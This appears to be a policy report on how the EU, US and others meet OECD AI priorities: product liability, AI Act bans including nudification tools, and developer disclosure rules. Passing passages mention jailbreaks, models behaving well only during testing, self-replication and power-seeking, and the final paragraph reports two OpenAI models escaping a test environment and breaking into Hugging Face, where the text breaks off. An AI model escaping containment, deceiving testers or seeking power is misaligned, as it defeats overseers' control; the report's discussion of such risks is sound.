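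Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails when the defect comes from software updates under the manufacturer's control, or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. The manufacturer would therefore be responsible for the faulty update to the dispenser.

A manufacturer's best defence might be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is known as the development risk defence. It could matter a great deal for AI, because a developer may not be able to predict how a model will behave in every situation. It is also in tension with the statement that manufacturers remain liable for unexpected behaviour, and courts will have to decide how far each applies.

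### What the new law leaves out

Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and any data used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring program, which is the OECD's example of an AI system that pursues the wrong objective, would therefore have to rely on other laws.

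There is a second gap in the woman's case, because the home-care firm used the agent but did not make it. A user becomes liable as a manufacturer only by substantially modifying a product and supplying it or putting it into service. If the firm had ignored warnings that the agent was behaving oddly, she would have to sue it under national fault law. The withdrawn directive would have helped her by giving her access to the firm's records and a presumption that its failure to monitor the agent had contributed to the double dose.

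The gap matters more for organisations that use AI to make decisions than for makers of consumer goods. A hospital, bank or public authority may cause harm by badly using an AI system that has no defect, and strict liability for defects does not cover that.

### National laws before the deadline

Member states had two years to put the directive into national law. By the late summer of 2026 only three had finished, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) by the law firm Reed Smith. Hungary was first, in December 2025, followed by Lithuania and Croatia. Another twelve had draft legislation, and seven had taken initial steps. Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

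Germany's lower house of parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled its vote on the new product liability law for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The governing coalition announced the same week, in the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), that the law had passed. From 9 December, German consumers will be able to claim compensation for lost data and for harm from apps and AI systems (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

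Austria is going to miss the deadline. Its consultation on a draft closed on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Such delays make things harder for victims, because under EU law a person ordinarily cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until parliament acts, an Austrian with the same injury as the woman in the example might have to rely on the old law and a judge willing to interpret it generously.

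With few exceptions, the directive forbids countries from setting stricter or more lenient rules, so that protection is the same everywhere. Reed Smith nevertheless found differences that could decide AI cases. Finland intends to keep its longstanding exclusion of the development risk defence, as the directive permits, while Germany retains the defence for most products. Finland and Sweden have also drafted a lower threshold for the rule on technically complex cases. The directive does not expressly allow this, so the courts may have to rule on it.

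Even where the new law is in place, it will take time to have much effect, because products already on the market before 9 December 2026 remain under the 1985 rules. The law treats a substantially modified system as a new product, whether the change comes from an update or from continuous learning, so AI may come under the new rules sooner than most goods. An ordinary security patch would not count as a substantial modification.

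### Lawsuits and bills in the United States

In the United States, liability for injuries mostly falls under state law, much of it made by judges, so courts are working out how it applies to AI case by case. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not, as Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Their complaints include claims that the chatbot fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or did too little to discourage them. Florida had sued in June, and OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

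These are allegations, and a victory for the states might depend on what OpenAI told the public about its product. Such a victory would not settle what an injured person must prove to get compensation. The private suits address that question more directly, but a ruling in one state does not bind the courts of another.

The same facts would make a difficult case in Europe too. The new directive covers medically recognised psychological harm and treats a chatbot as a product, but it does not count information as a product. A court would have to decide whether dangerous advice is a defect in the software or merely bad information. The withdrawn directive might not have helped, since it excluded harm that follows when a person considers an AI system's advice and then acts on it.

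Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting liability for AI. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced three months earlier, would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI tools, if the developers publish information about their models. California has passed a narrower law, AB 316, which bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously. In the woman's case, that would stop the manufacturer from blaming the agent, but she would still have to prove the rest of her claim.

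### Does liability deter the use of AI?

Opponents of special liability rules for AI argue that the fear of lawsuits will discourage companies from building or adopting it. Small firms may bear the greatest burden. Januschewsky, who develops software in Austria, thinks the new product liability law matters more than the AI Act to small businesses that write their own programs.

Supporters reply that businesses already worry about liability, and that uncertainty is a large part of the reason. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)496* (2022) cites a 2020 survey in which liability was the most important external obstacle (43%) for companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so. Insurers have to estimate how often claims will succeed and how much they will cost, which is hard when it is unclear how courts will apply old rules to new technology. On this view,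 clear rules make the risk predictable enough for companies to insure against it and include the cost in their prices.

The survey does not settle the argument. A company might be worried because the rules are unclear, because it expects to lose under clear ones, or because someone else's AI might harm it and leave it with no remedy. Clearer rules would ease the first and third worries but not the second.

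Whether liability deters companies also depends on who has to pay. The survey asked companies about using AI, whereas the new directive places strict liability chiefly on manufacturers. A home-care firm might be more willing to adopt a dispensing agent if it knew the manufacturer would have to compensate patients for defects. The withdrawn directive would have made the firm itself easier to sue. The argument that liability discourages AI adoption is therefore stronger against the withdrawn directive, while the argument that it discourages AI development is stronger against the new one.

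Clear rules are not enough to make a risk cheap to insure. Under the new product liability directive, an insurer would know who had to pay but could still face very large losses, because a fault in one widely used model could injure many people at once. The directive also forbids countries to cap a manufacturer's liability and forbids companies to exclude it by contract. It makes some concessions to industry. Liability usually ends after ten years, and a small software company can agree with the manufacturer that uses its code that the manufacturer will not seek compensation from it.

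Claims brought under the directive should provide better evidence. Member states must publish the final judgments of their higher courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database, which will help insurers estimate their costs. The Commission must also evaluate the law by December 2030, covering the availability of insurance and including a comparison with OECD countries. It is plausible that the new rules will make AI insurable, and also that they will drive developers away, but neither prediction has been tested yet.

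### The date and match tests

The new directive narrowly fails the date test. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is dated 23 October 2024, three weeks before the OECD released the 2024 report. It appeared in the Official Journal four days after the report and entered into force on 8 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The Commission had proposed it two years earlier, so the report cannot have caused it. The national laws implementing it came later, but EU law obliged governments to pass them.

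The new product liability directive does much of what the OECD asked. It settles that software is a product, identifies who must pay, and gives victims a realistic way to prove their case when a defective system injures them or damages their property. It matches the priority only partly, because the priority concerns AI harms in general and the directive leaves out discrimination, financial loss and careless use of a system that works properly. The withdrawn AI liability proposal would have narrowed the last of these gaps. The Commission moved away from the priority when it dropped that proposal after the 2024 report appeared, although national fault law still applies and courts can judge a company's conduct against some new duties in the AI Act.

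The United States is further from matching the priority at the federal level. The AI LEAD Act would come close by giving victims a national basis for their claims. The suits that state attorneys general brought against OpenAI may clarify the law in particular states, but they are not actions by an OECD member government.

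## The uses of AI that the EU has banned

The OECD's second priority is for governments to consider restricting or preventing certain "red line" uses of AI. The EU had already gone further before the list came out, with Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which bans eight practices, including social scoring and most live facial recognition by police. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. In 2026 the EU added two bans, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026.

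### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

A red line can limit what people do with AI, what an AI system does by itself, or what it is able to do. Social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their conduct and treats some of them worse as a result, is a use of AI. The software may be capable of it, but the law forbids anyone to use it that way. Self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself without human approval, is a behaviour of the system itself. There may be no user to punish, so the developer has to prevent it when building the system.

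A red line on capabilities would keep a system off the market because of what it could do, even if it had never done it. For example, experts at a meeting in London in December 2025 discussed barring the release of AI with "superhuman persuasion" abilities, according to *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a summary by the AI governance non-profit The Future Society.

The distinction between uses and behaviours is central to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a late 2025 post on the OECD's AI blog that gives only its authors' opinions. Some subjects, such as surveillance, can be covered by both kinds of red line. A red line on use would forbid the authorities to carry out mass surveillance in public places, while one on behaviour would require an AI agent to refuse to track its user's neighbours, even if the user ordered it to.

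The OECD's priority covers only uses of AI, so a government worried about AI self-replication would find more help in the priorities on risk management and safety research.

The EU took the same approach. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, Article 5 prohibits practices rather than the underlying technology, so the same software can be legal in one setting and illegal in another.

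### The eight original bans

Each ban has conditions, and most have exceptions. The table summarises Article 5, which *Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces online with the 2026 changes.

| Practice | When the ban applies | What stays outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal or deceptive techniques distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | Persuasion that is unlikely to do significant harm |
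| Exploiting vulnerability | The system takes advantage of age, disability or poverty, with the same likely harm | Systems that are unlikely to do significant harm |
| Social scoring | A score based on conduct or personality leads to treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the original setting | Ordinary credit scoring, which is high-risk |
| Predicting crime | The system predicts that someone will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment based on objective facts about a crime |
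| Scraping faces | The system gathers facial images indiscriminately to build a recognition database | Targeted collection |
| Recognising emotions | The system infers people's emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety purposes |
| Sorting people by biometric data | The system infers traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation from people's bodies | Labelling of lawfully acquired data |
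| Live identification by police | Police identify people at a distance in public places | Three kinds of search, under strict conditions |

The scope of some bans depends on a single word. A tool that rates someone's likelihood of offending "solely" from a personality profile is illegal, but the same tool may lawfully help a detective who already has objective, verifiable facts linking that person to a crime. A shopping app that tricks people into small purchases may escape the ban on manipulation because the harm is not "significant", although consumer law may still forbid it.

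The Act also does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, to research before a product reaches the market, or to people's private, non-professional use. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a company selling one facial recognition system to both the police and the intelligence services must still comply. A practice that Article 5 allows may still break the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

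The European Commission published guidelines on the bans two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what Article 5 means. The Commission interprets the bans to cover general-purpose systems such as chatbots, and to bar companies from releasing a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way or be used in one.

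The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

### How exceptions shape the ban on live facial recognition

Real-time remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, without significant delay, usually by comparing faces on camera with a database. Article 5 bans its use only for law enforcement in places open to the public. This is the only one of the eight original bans that covers use alone, so companies can still sell the equipment.

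Police may use such a system where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find or identify someone suspected of a listed serious crime, such as murder or rape, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

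If police want to scan faces at a railway station to find an abducted child, their country must already have a law allowing such searches, because the Act does not itself authorise them. The police may look only for specific people, and they must limit the search in time and area. They must also assess its effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database.

A judge or an independent authority must approve the search in advance. In an emergency the police can start at once and apply within 24 hours, but if they are refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. The police cannot make a decision that has adverse legal consequences for someone based on a match alone, so an officer could not hold a man only because the system matched his face to the kidnapper's. The police must also notify the regulators responsible for AI and data protection each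 time they use the system.

The ban has so many exceptions and conditions that it works more like a strict licensing system. The ban is still complete in any country that passes no law allowing the exceptions, and countries may adopt stricter rules than the EU's. But a camera has to scan every passenger's face to find one child, and once a city has installed the cameras and software for rare emergencies, it becomes easier to argue for using them more often.

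There are also ways around the ban. If the police search recorded footage instead of a live feed, they come under the rules for high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main duties in those rules. The Act does not apply at all to an intelligence service that uses the same technology purely for national security.

This ban is not a red line if a red line must hold whatever the benefits, because lawmakers made exceptions where they thought the benefits were worth the intrusion. It does fit the OECD's softer wording, which covers restricting a use as well as preventing it.

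### The bans on nudification tools and child sexual abuse material

"Nudification" apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude or sexual image. Pressure for a ban grew in early 2026, after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, produced sexualised images of people without their consent. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes a global outcry. The European Commission and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened formal investigations.

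The European Parliament was already considering a suitable bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. The proposal left Article 5 unchanged, but several political groups and governments saw a chance to add a ban. Negotiators agreed on a text with new prohibitions in May 2026, and the law entered into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026).

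The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits companies from offering an AI system intended to make the forbidden material. It also prohibits them from offering a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes, if that system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This second rule extends the ban beyond specialised apps to general image generators and chatbots such as Grok.

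Possible safeguards include removing harmful images from the training data, training the model to refuse requests for the banned material, filtering what it produces, and acting on reports of misuse. Safeguards are adequate if they keep up with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the system from producing such material or make this sufficiently unlikely. An organisation that uses an AI system breaks the ban only if it intends to make such material.

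The ban on intimate images covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Cartoons and medical images made with consent remain legal, as do edits that only change the background or brightness of an existing nude photograph. An image that puts a real woman in a bikini also falls outside the ban as long as it reveals no intimate parts, even if she objects to it.

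The ban on child sexual abuse material has no exception for consent and covers wholly synthetic images. It does not apply to activities that national law recognises as legitimate, such as a police investigation or a test of whether a model will produce the material.

The AI Act probably does not apply to private users, because it regulates "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If a teenager uses an app to make a fake nude image from a classmate's photograph, the company behind the app may have broken the Act, but any case against the teenager would be brought under criminal law.

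### Enforcement so far

National authorities have been able to enforce the original bans since 2 August 2025, but early in 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum found that none had announced any action. Responsibility for enforcement is spread across different regulators. For example, an Irish bill published in February 2026 would divide it among the central bank, the Workplace Relations Commission, the media regulator and the data protection authority, with a new AI office to co-ordinate them.

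Enforcement of the wider Act began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Authorities still appear to have announced no fines under Article 5. The lack of fines is weak evidence that the bans have failed, because some companies may have dropped illegal products before anyone investigated, and privacy regulators had already acted against some of the same practices under the GDPR. But nobody yet knows how strictly the authorities or the courts will interpret the bans' conditions.

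On the first day of the nudification ban, the European Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading, according to its announcement, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. It sent these requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so they were not yet enforcement of the AI Act. Victims can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. The Commission's guidelines on the new bans are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

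Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible from Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. Together the sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main precaution was to make users tick a box or dismiss a warning about consent. That is unlikely to be enough, since the regulation calls for reliable ways to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted.

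Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a photorealistic image of a person who did not exist. None rejected the image because of its content, eight began to undress the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The test could not prove that the sites were breaking the law, because the ban protects only identifiable people. A proper test would need photographs of real people, and Mantzarlis suggests that regulators could create a legal way to use donated ones. Otherwise, regulators would need to see how the sites process users' pictures.

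Fines may do little to deter these sites. Many operate from outside the EU, and under the rule for small companies, a company with annual sales of €2 million would face a maximum fine of €140,000. Pressure on the companies that the sites depend on may work better. The sites that Mantzarlis examined relied on mainstream firms such as Cloudflare and Google, and losing a host or an app store listing can make a service harder to reach. But that does not remove the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. At least two of the sites sent photographs to what they labelled as Qwen, a model that its developer, Alibaba, lets anyone download.

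Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, also recommend duties for app stores, payment companies and hosts. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The 50 include members whose names appeared only on pages advertising nudification tools or in old search records. The researchers found manipulated sexual images of eight members still online, all women.

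### Bans outside the EU and the two tests

No OECD country outside the EU appears to have a national law with a comparable list of prohibited uses. *AI governance through global red lines* lists existing red lines in the EU AI Act and in state laws in Texas, New York and California on matters such as the manipulation of children and unlawful deepfakes. It also lists proposals to ban social scoring and autonomous weapons in Brazil, which is outside the OECD, but these had not become law.

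International texts cover more countries than EU law but require less. UNESCO's non-binding 2021 recommendation on AI ethics opposes social scoring and mass surveillance. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, obliges its parties to assess whether they need to ban or suspend uses they consider incompatible with human rights. This is very close to the OECD's advice to "consider approaches", and it leaves the decision to each government.

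The United States and the United Kingdom have concentrated on removing sexual deepfakes. Both now require platforms to take them down within 48 hours, whereas the EU has set no fixed deadline, according to Shultz and colleagues. A removal deadline complements a ban on the tool, because the deadline limits how far an existing image spreads and the ban is meant to stop people from making new ones.

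The EU adopted the eight original bans, like the rest of the original AI Act, before the report came out, so the report could not have prompted them, even though they took effect later, in February 2025. The two new bans came after the report, but the sequence of events suggests that Grok was the cause. The American and British removal rules also came after the report.

The EU's bans match the priority well, even as the OECD's blog post more firmly words it. They match it less well on surveillance, the OECD's leading example, because of the exceptions for police and national security. The removal rules match it only partly, because they deal with images after someone has made them. Most other members outside the EU have done little that counts toward the priority beyond supporting international texts.

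### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Campaigners have tried to extend red lines to the rest of the world. On 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, The Future Society and other organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. It was signed by over 50 organisations and more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and leading AI scientists.

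The campaign's supporters argue that national bans cannot contain dangers that cross borders, and that companies and countries will cut corners on safety unless their rivals accept the same limits. They want red lines on AI behaviours as well as uses, which goes well beyond the OECD's priority.

The London meeting in December 2025 followed up on the Call. Seventy-six experts from 16 countries attended, including staff of AI companies, government safety institutes, the OECD and UNESCO. Ideas that gained support included bans on AI that can launch nuclear weapons on its own, AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons, and systems that rewrite themselves while running. None of these ideas had the agreement of all participants.

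The participants broadly agreed that waiting for an ambitious treaty would be a mistake. Rivalry between the United States and China made binding limits unlikely, and governments might cite national security to exempt themselves. They preferred smaller steps, such as writing red lines into public contracts and industry-specific rules. For weapons of mass destruction, several wanted to build on existing treaties because new ones might be weaker.

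As of early December 2026, governments appear to have reached no agreement of the kind the Call demanded, with less than four weeks left. The closest they have come was at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, where 27 countries and the EU pledged to identify levels of risk that advanced AI should not exceed without adequate safeguards, but did not agree on what those levels were.

### The case for and against outright bans

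Some members of the expert group had doubts about bans too. At their meeting on the day the 2024 report came out, they discussed a proposed project on red lines. According to the OECD summary, one expert warned that bans could also stop useful applications and suggested studying how to prevent harmful practices with fewer side effects. A year later in London, some experts wanted strict bans on AI products that could manipulate children, while others feared that broad bans would restrict children's freedom of expression and deprive them of good tutoring.

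One reply is to draft bans narrowly. The EU's lawmakers defended the nudification ban as a proportionate limit on free expression because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented. Developers can still build powerful image generators if they add safeguards. But narrow drafting makes a law harder to understand. A small company that cannot tell whether its safeguards are "reasonable and adequate" may withdraw a legal product to be safe, which is the side effect the expert had in mind.

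AI behaviours are even harder to define. Some people want to prohibit AI systems from seeking power, but requesting more computing time to finish a legitimate task could also count as seeking power, since the system is acquiring resources. Self-replication is easier to define because it is an identifiable action. *AI governance through global red lines* proposes describing what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. This seems workable where experts broadly agree on the cases. It will not settle disputes over how much persuasion or self-improvement is too much, since any threshold on a continuous scale is partly arbitrary.

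Verification may be the most serious problem. A regulator can enforce a ban on a use by investigating what a person or company did, but enforcing a ban on a behaviour before release requires showing that a system will not misbehave in situations nobody has tried. The blog post concedes that developers of large language models probably cannot show this. They do not fully understand how the models work, and users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the safeguards. A model may also behave well only during testing.

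The blog post argues that the burden of proof should stay on the developer, just as the operator of a nuclear plant must show that an accident is extremely unlikely before starting the reactor, however difficult the engineering is. The analogy is reasonable for the gravest dangers, but applying it strictly could keep most of today's chatbots off the market. The objection that bans block useful applications would then apply on a far larger scale, and supporters of behavioural red lines need to explain why the risk justifies the loss.

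Some approaches are less demanding. The nudification ban requires safeguards that work well by current standards, not proof that they will never fail. Participants in London discussed a system in which governments set the acceptable level of risk and licensed independent bodies check whether companies meet it. Either approach would let more products reach the market, but it would mean accepting that some will occasionally do what the rules are meant to prevent.

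Bans are easiest to justify when the harm is severe and hard to undo, and the ban sacrifices little of value. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case. Fake nudes of people who have not consented are nearly as clear, because taking an image down or paying compensation cannot make people forget what they saw. Live facial recognition is a much harder case, because it threatens everyone's privacy but might also help find an abducted child.

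## Disclosure by AI developers, voluntary and required

AI developers know far more about their models than regulators, customers or the public do. The OECD's third priority is for governments to require or promote disclosure of key information about some types of AI system, which would narrow that gap. The OECD runs a voluntary disclosure scheme for the G7, while the EU AI Act and a California law, SB 53, require developers to disclose information.

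### What developers can disclose, and to whom

A summary of a model's training data helps authors and publishers find out whether a developer has used their work. It also gives researchers early hints of what the model may do badly, such as answering in a language that rarely appears in the data. Test results help a company decide whether a model is reliable enough for its purposes, and a regulator can try to reproduce them. A description of safety measures puts a developer's promises on record, so outsiders can notice if the developer breaks them. Incident reports cover failures that testing missed, and other developers can use them to check their own models for the same fault.

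Some of this information would be dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a model's safeguards stop it from helping someone make a pathogen would let a regulator judge the safeguards, but it would also show an attacker how to get around them. Lawmakers have usually responded by requiring a short version for the public and a fuller one for officials. A company that builds its product on another developer's model needs something in between, mainly an honest account of what the model cannot do. But confidential reports to officials are a poor substitute for publication, because journalists, academics and competitors may spot errors that a small regulator would miss.

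### The Hiroshima reporting framework

During Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 drew up the Hiroshima code of conduct, which recommends 11 actions to organisations that develop advanced AI. According to the think tank Brookings, G7 members promised in March 2024 to monitor, with the OECD's help, how organisations applied the code. The OECD piloted a reporting framework that summer and launched the final version in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris.

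Organisations choose whether to report, and the OECD publishes their answers under their names. The questions cover seven themes:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and keeping information secure
- transparency reporting
- governance within the organisation and handling of incidents
- showing where content came from and whether it is authentic
- research and investment
- advancing human and global interests

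Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that committed themselves to taking part at the launch. Seven were Japanese, including Fujitsu, NTT and Softbank. The other six were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The OECD published 25 reports in 2025, as the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* recounts. They varied a good deal in length. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, list one of 10 pages from ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese company, one of 18 from Hitachi and one of 23 from Amazon. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.)

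The OECD launched a simplified version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, which makes it easier to count how many organisations follow a practice. It also has separate questions for organisations that develop models, those that build applications and those that only use AI, and it covers AI agents. The OECD wanted more small firms to take part.

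More than 50 organisations pledged to report under the new version, according to the OECD (2026). They included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, as well as Fayston Preparatory School and the Paris public transport operator RATP. Anthropic and Google, which had committed to the first version, were not on the list. Meta and xAI were on neither this list nor the 2025 one. The list is only a rough guide to who reports, since companies can report without pledging and those that pledge may never report.

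The OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026, so at least 20 of the organisations that pledged had apparently not yet reported. The OECD had encouraged organisations to report by 1 September to be included in its next review, and the deadline is now 15 January 2027.

### What the reports show about AI agents

The most detailed findings so far concern AI agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, by Russo and Choi, reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy them. Some have a handful of agents for internal research, while others have put agents into thousands of product releases.

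Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 explain how they deal with agents when managing risk over a system's lifecycle. Only eight describe assessing the whole system in which an agent works, including its tools, the data it can reach and the other software it connects to. Assessing the whole system matters because a model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous when it has access to a company's email and payment systems. Being small does not seem to prevent such an assessment, since one of the eight is a micro-enterprise that checks what each AI tool could do "without human action".

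The omissions in these answers are more informative than the practices they describe. Organisations have every reason to mention good practices in a public questionnaire, so if 18 of the 26 do not describe assessing the whole system, many of them probably do not do it. The positive answers are harder to interpret because the OECD makes each organisation responsible for the accuracy of its own report, and warns that listing an organisation neither endorses its practices nor certifies that it follows the code. Participation was also voluntary, so organisations with practices they did not want to disclose could decline.

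### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires developers to disclose information. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, summarise its training data and adopt a copyright policy. The summary is public, while the documentation is for regulators, who can request it, and for companies that build on the model and need to know its capabilities and limits.

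The basic duties apply to models trained with at least about 10²³ arithmetic operations, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The extra duties for models with systemic risk start at 10²⁵ operations and include protecting the model against intruders. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can also impose the extra duties on a model below that threshold if it considers the model dangerous enough.

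The Act describes these extra duties only broadly. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and a company that does not sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Under the code, developers must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts. Companies complained that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to property or the environment.

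The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler draws on experience of representing such companies and describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office has also opened confidential channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that it still intends to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers.

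### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (California governor's office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits and allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

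SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, goes through the duties section by section. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they deal with catastrophic risk, and then follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework has to cover, among other things:

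- how the company decides that a model has become dangerously capable
- how it protects unreleased models from theft
- whether and how it uses outside evaluators
- how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use

The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 requires all developers of frontier models, whatever their revenue, to publish a transparency report by the time they release a model. The report covers the model's intended uses, any restrictions on them, and summaries of the risk assessments carried out under the framework. SB 53 itself does not require developers to describe their training data. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.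 Large developers also send the office a summary every three months of the risks they have found in using their own models internally.

Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. The law also protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities, so officials have some chance of learning what a published framework leaves out.

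### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, copies most of SB 53's requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations and requires large developers to register with the state. Unlike SB 53, it does not protect whistleblowers.

Illinois has gone further by requiring third-party evaluation. Legislators in California and New York included similar requirements in earlier drafts but removed them, in New York after fierce opposition. In autumn 2026, California instead enacted two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, that set up an official framework for auditing AI, including independent verification organisations. Connecticut and Virginia already had such laws, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

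### The three schemes compared

| | Hiroshima framework | EU AI Act and code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Nobody; organisations volunteer | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties from 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Content | Answers on seven themes | Training-data summary and documentation; risk assessments and incidents for the largest models | Safety framework, report on each new model, incidents |
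| Audience | The public | The public for the training-data summary; mostly regulators and business customers for the rest | The public for frameworks and model reports; state officials for incidents |
| Verification | None by the OECD | AI Office can demand documents and examine models; outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | Attorney general can sue; outside evaluation is optional |
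| Maximum penalty | None | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Large companies can face much higher penalties in the EU than in California. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined about $300 million in the EU, while reaching that amount in California would take 300 separate violations.

The EU also covers many more models than California does. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in May 2026, and around 15 more between that and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. These are estimates for notable models, so the counts may miss some.

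### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Incident reporting is meant to reveal such failures, and this one exposed weaknesses in both laws.

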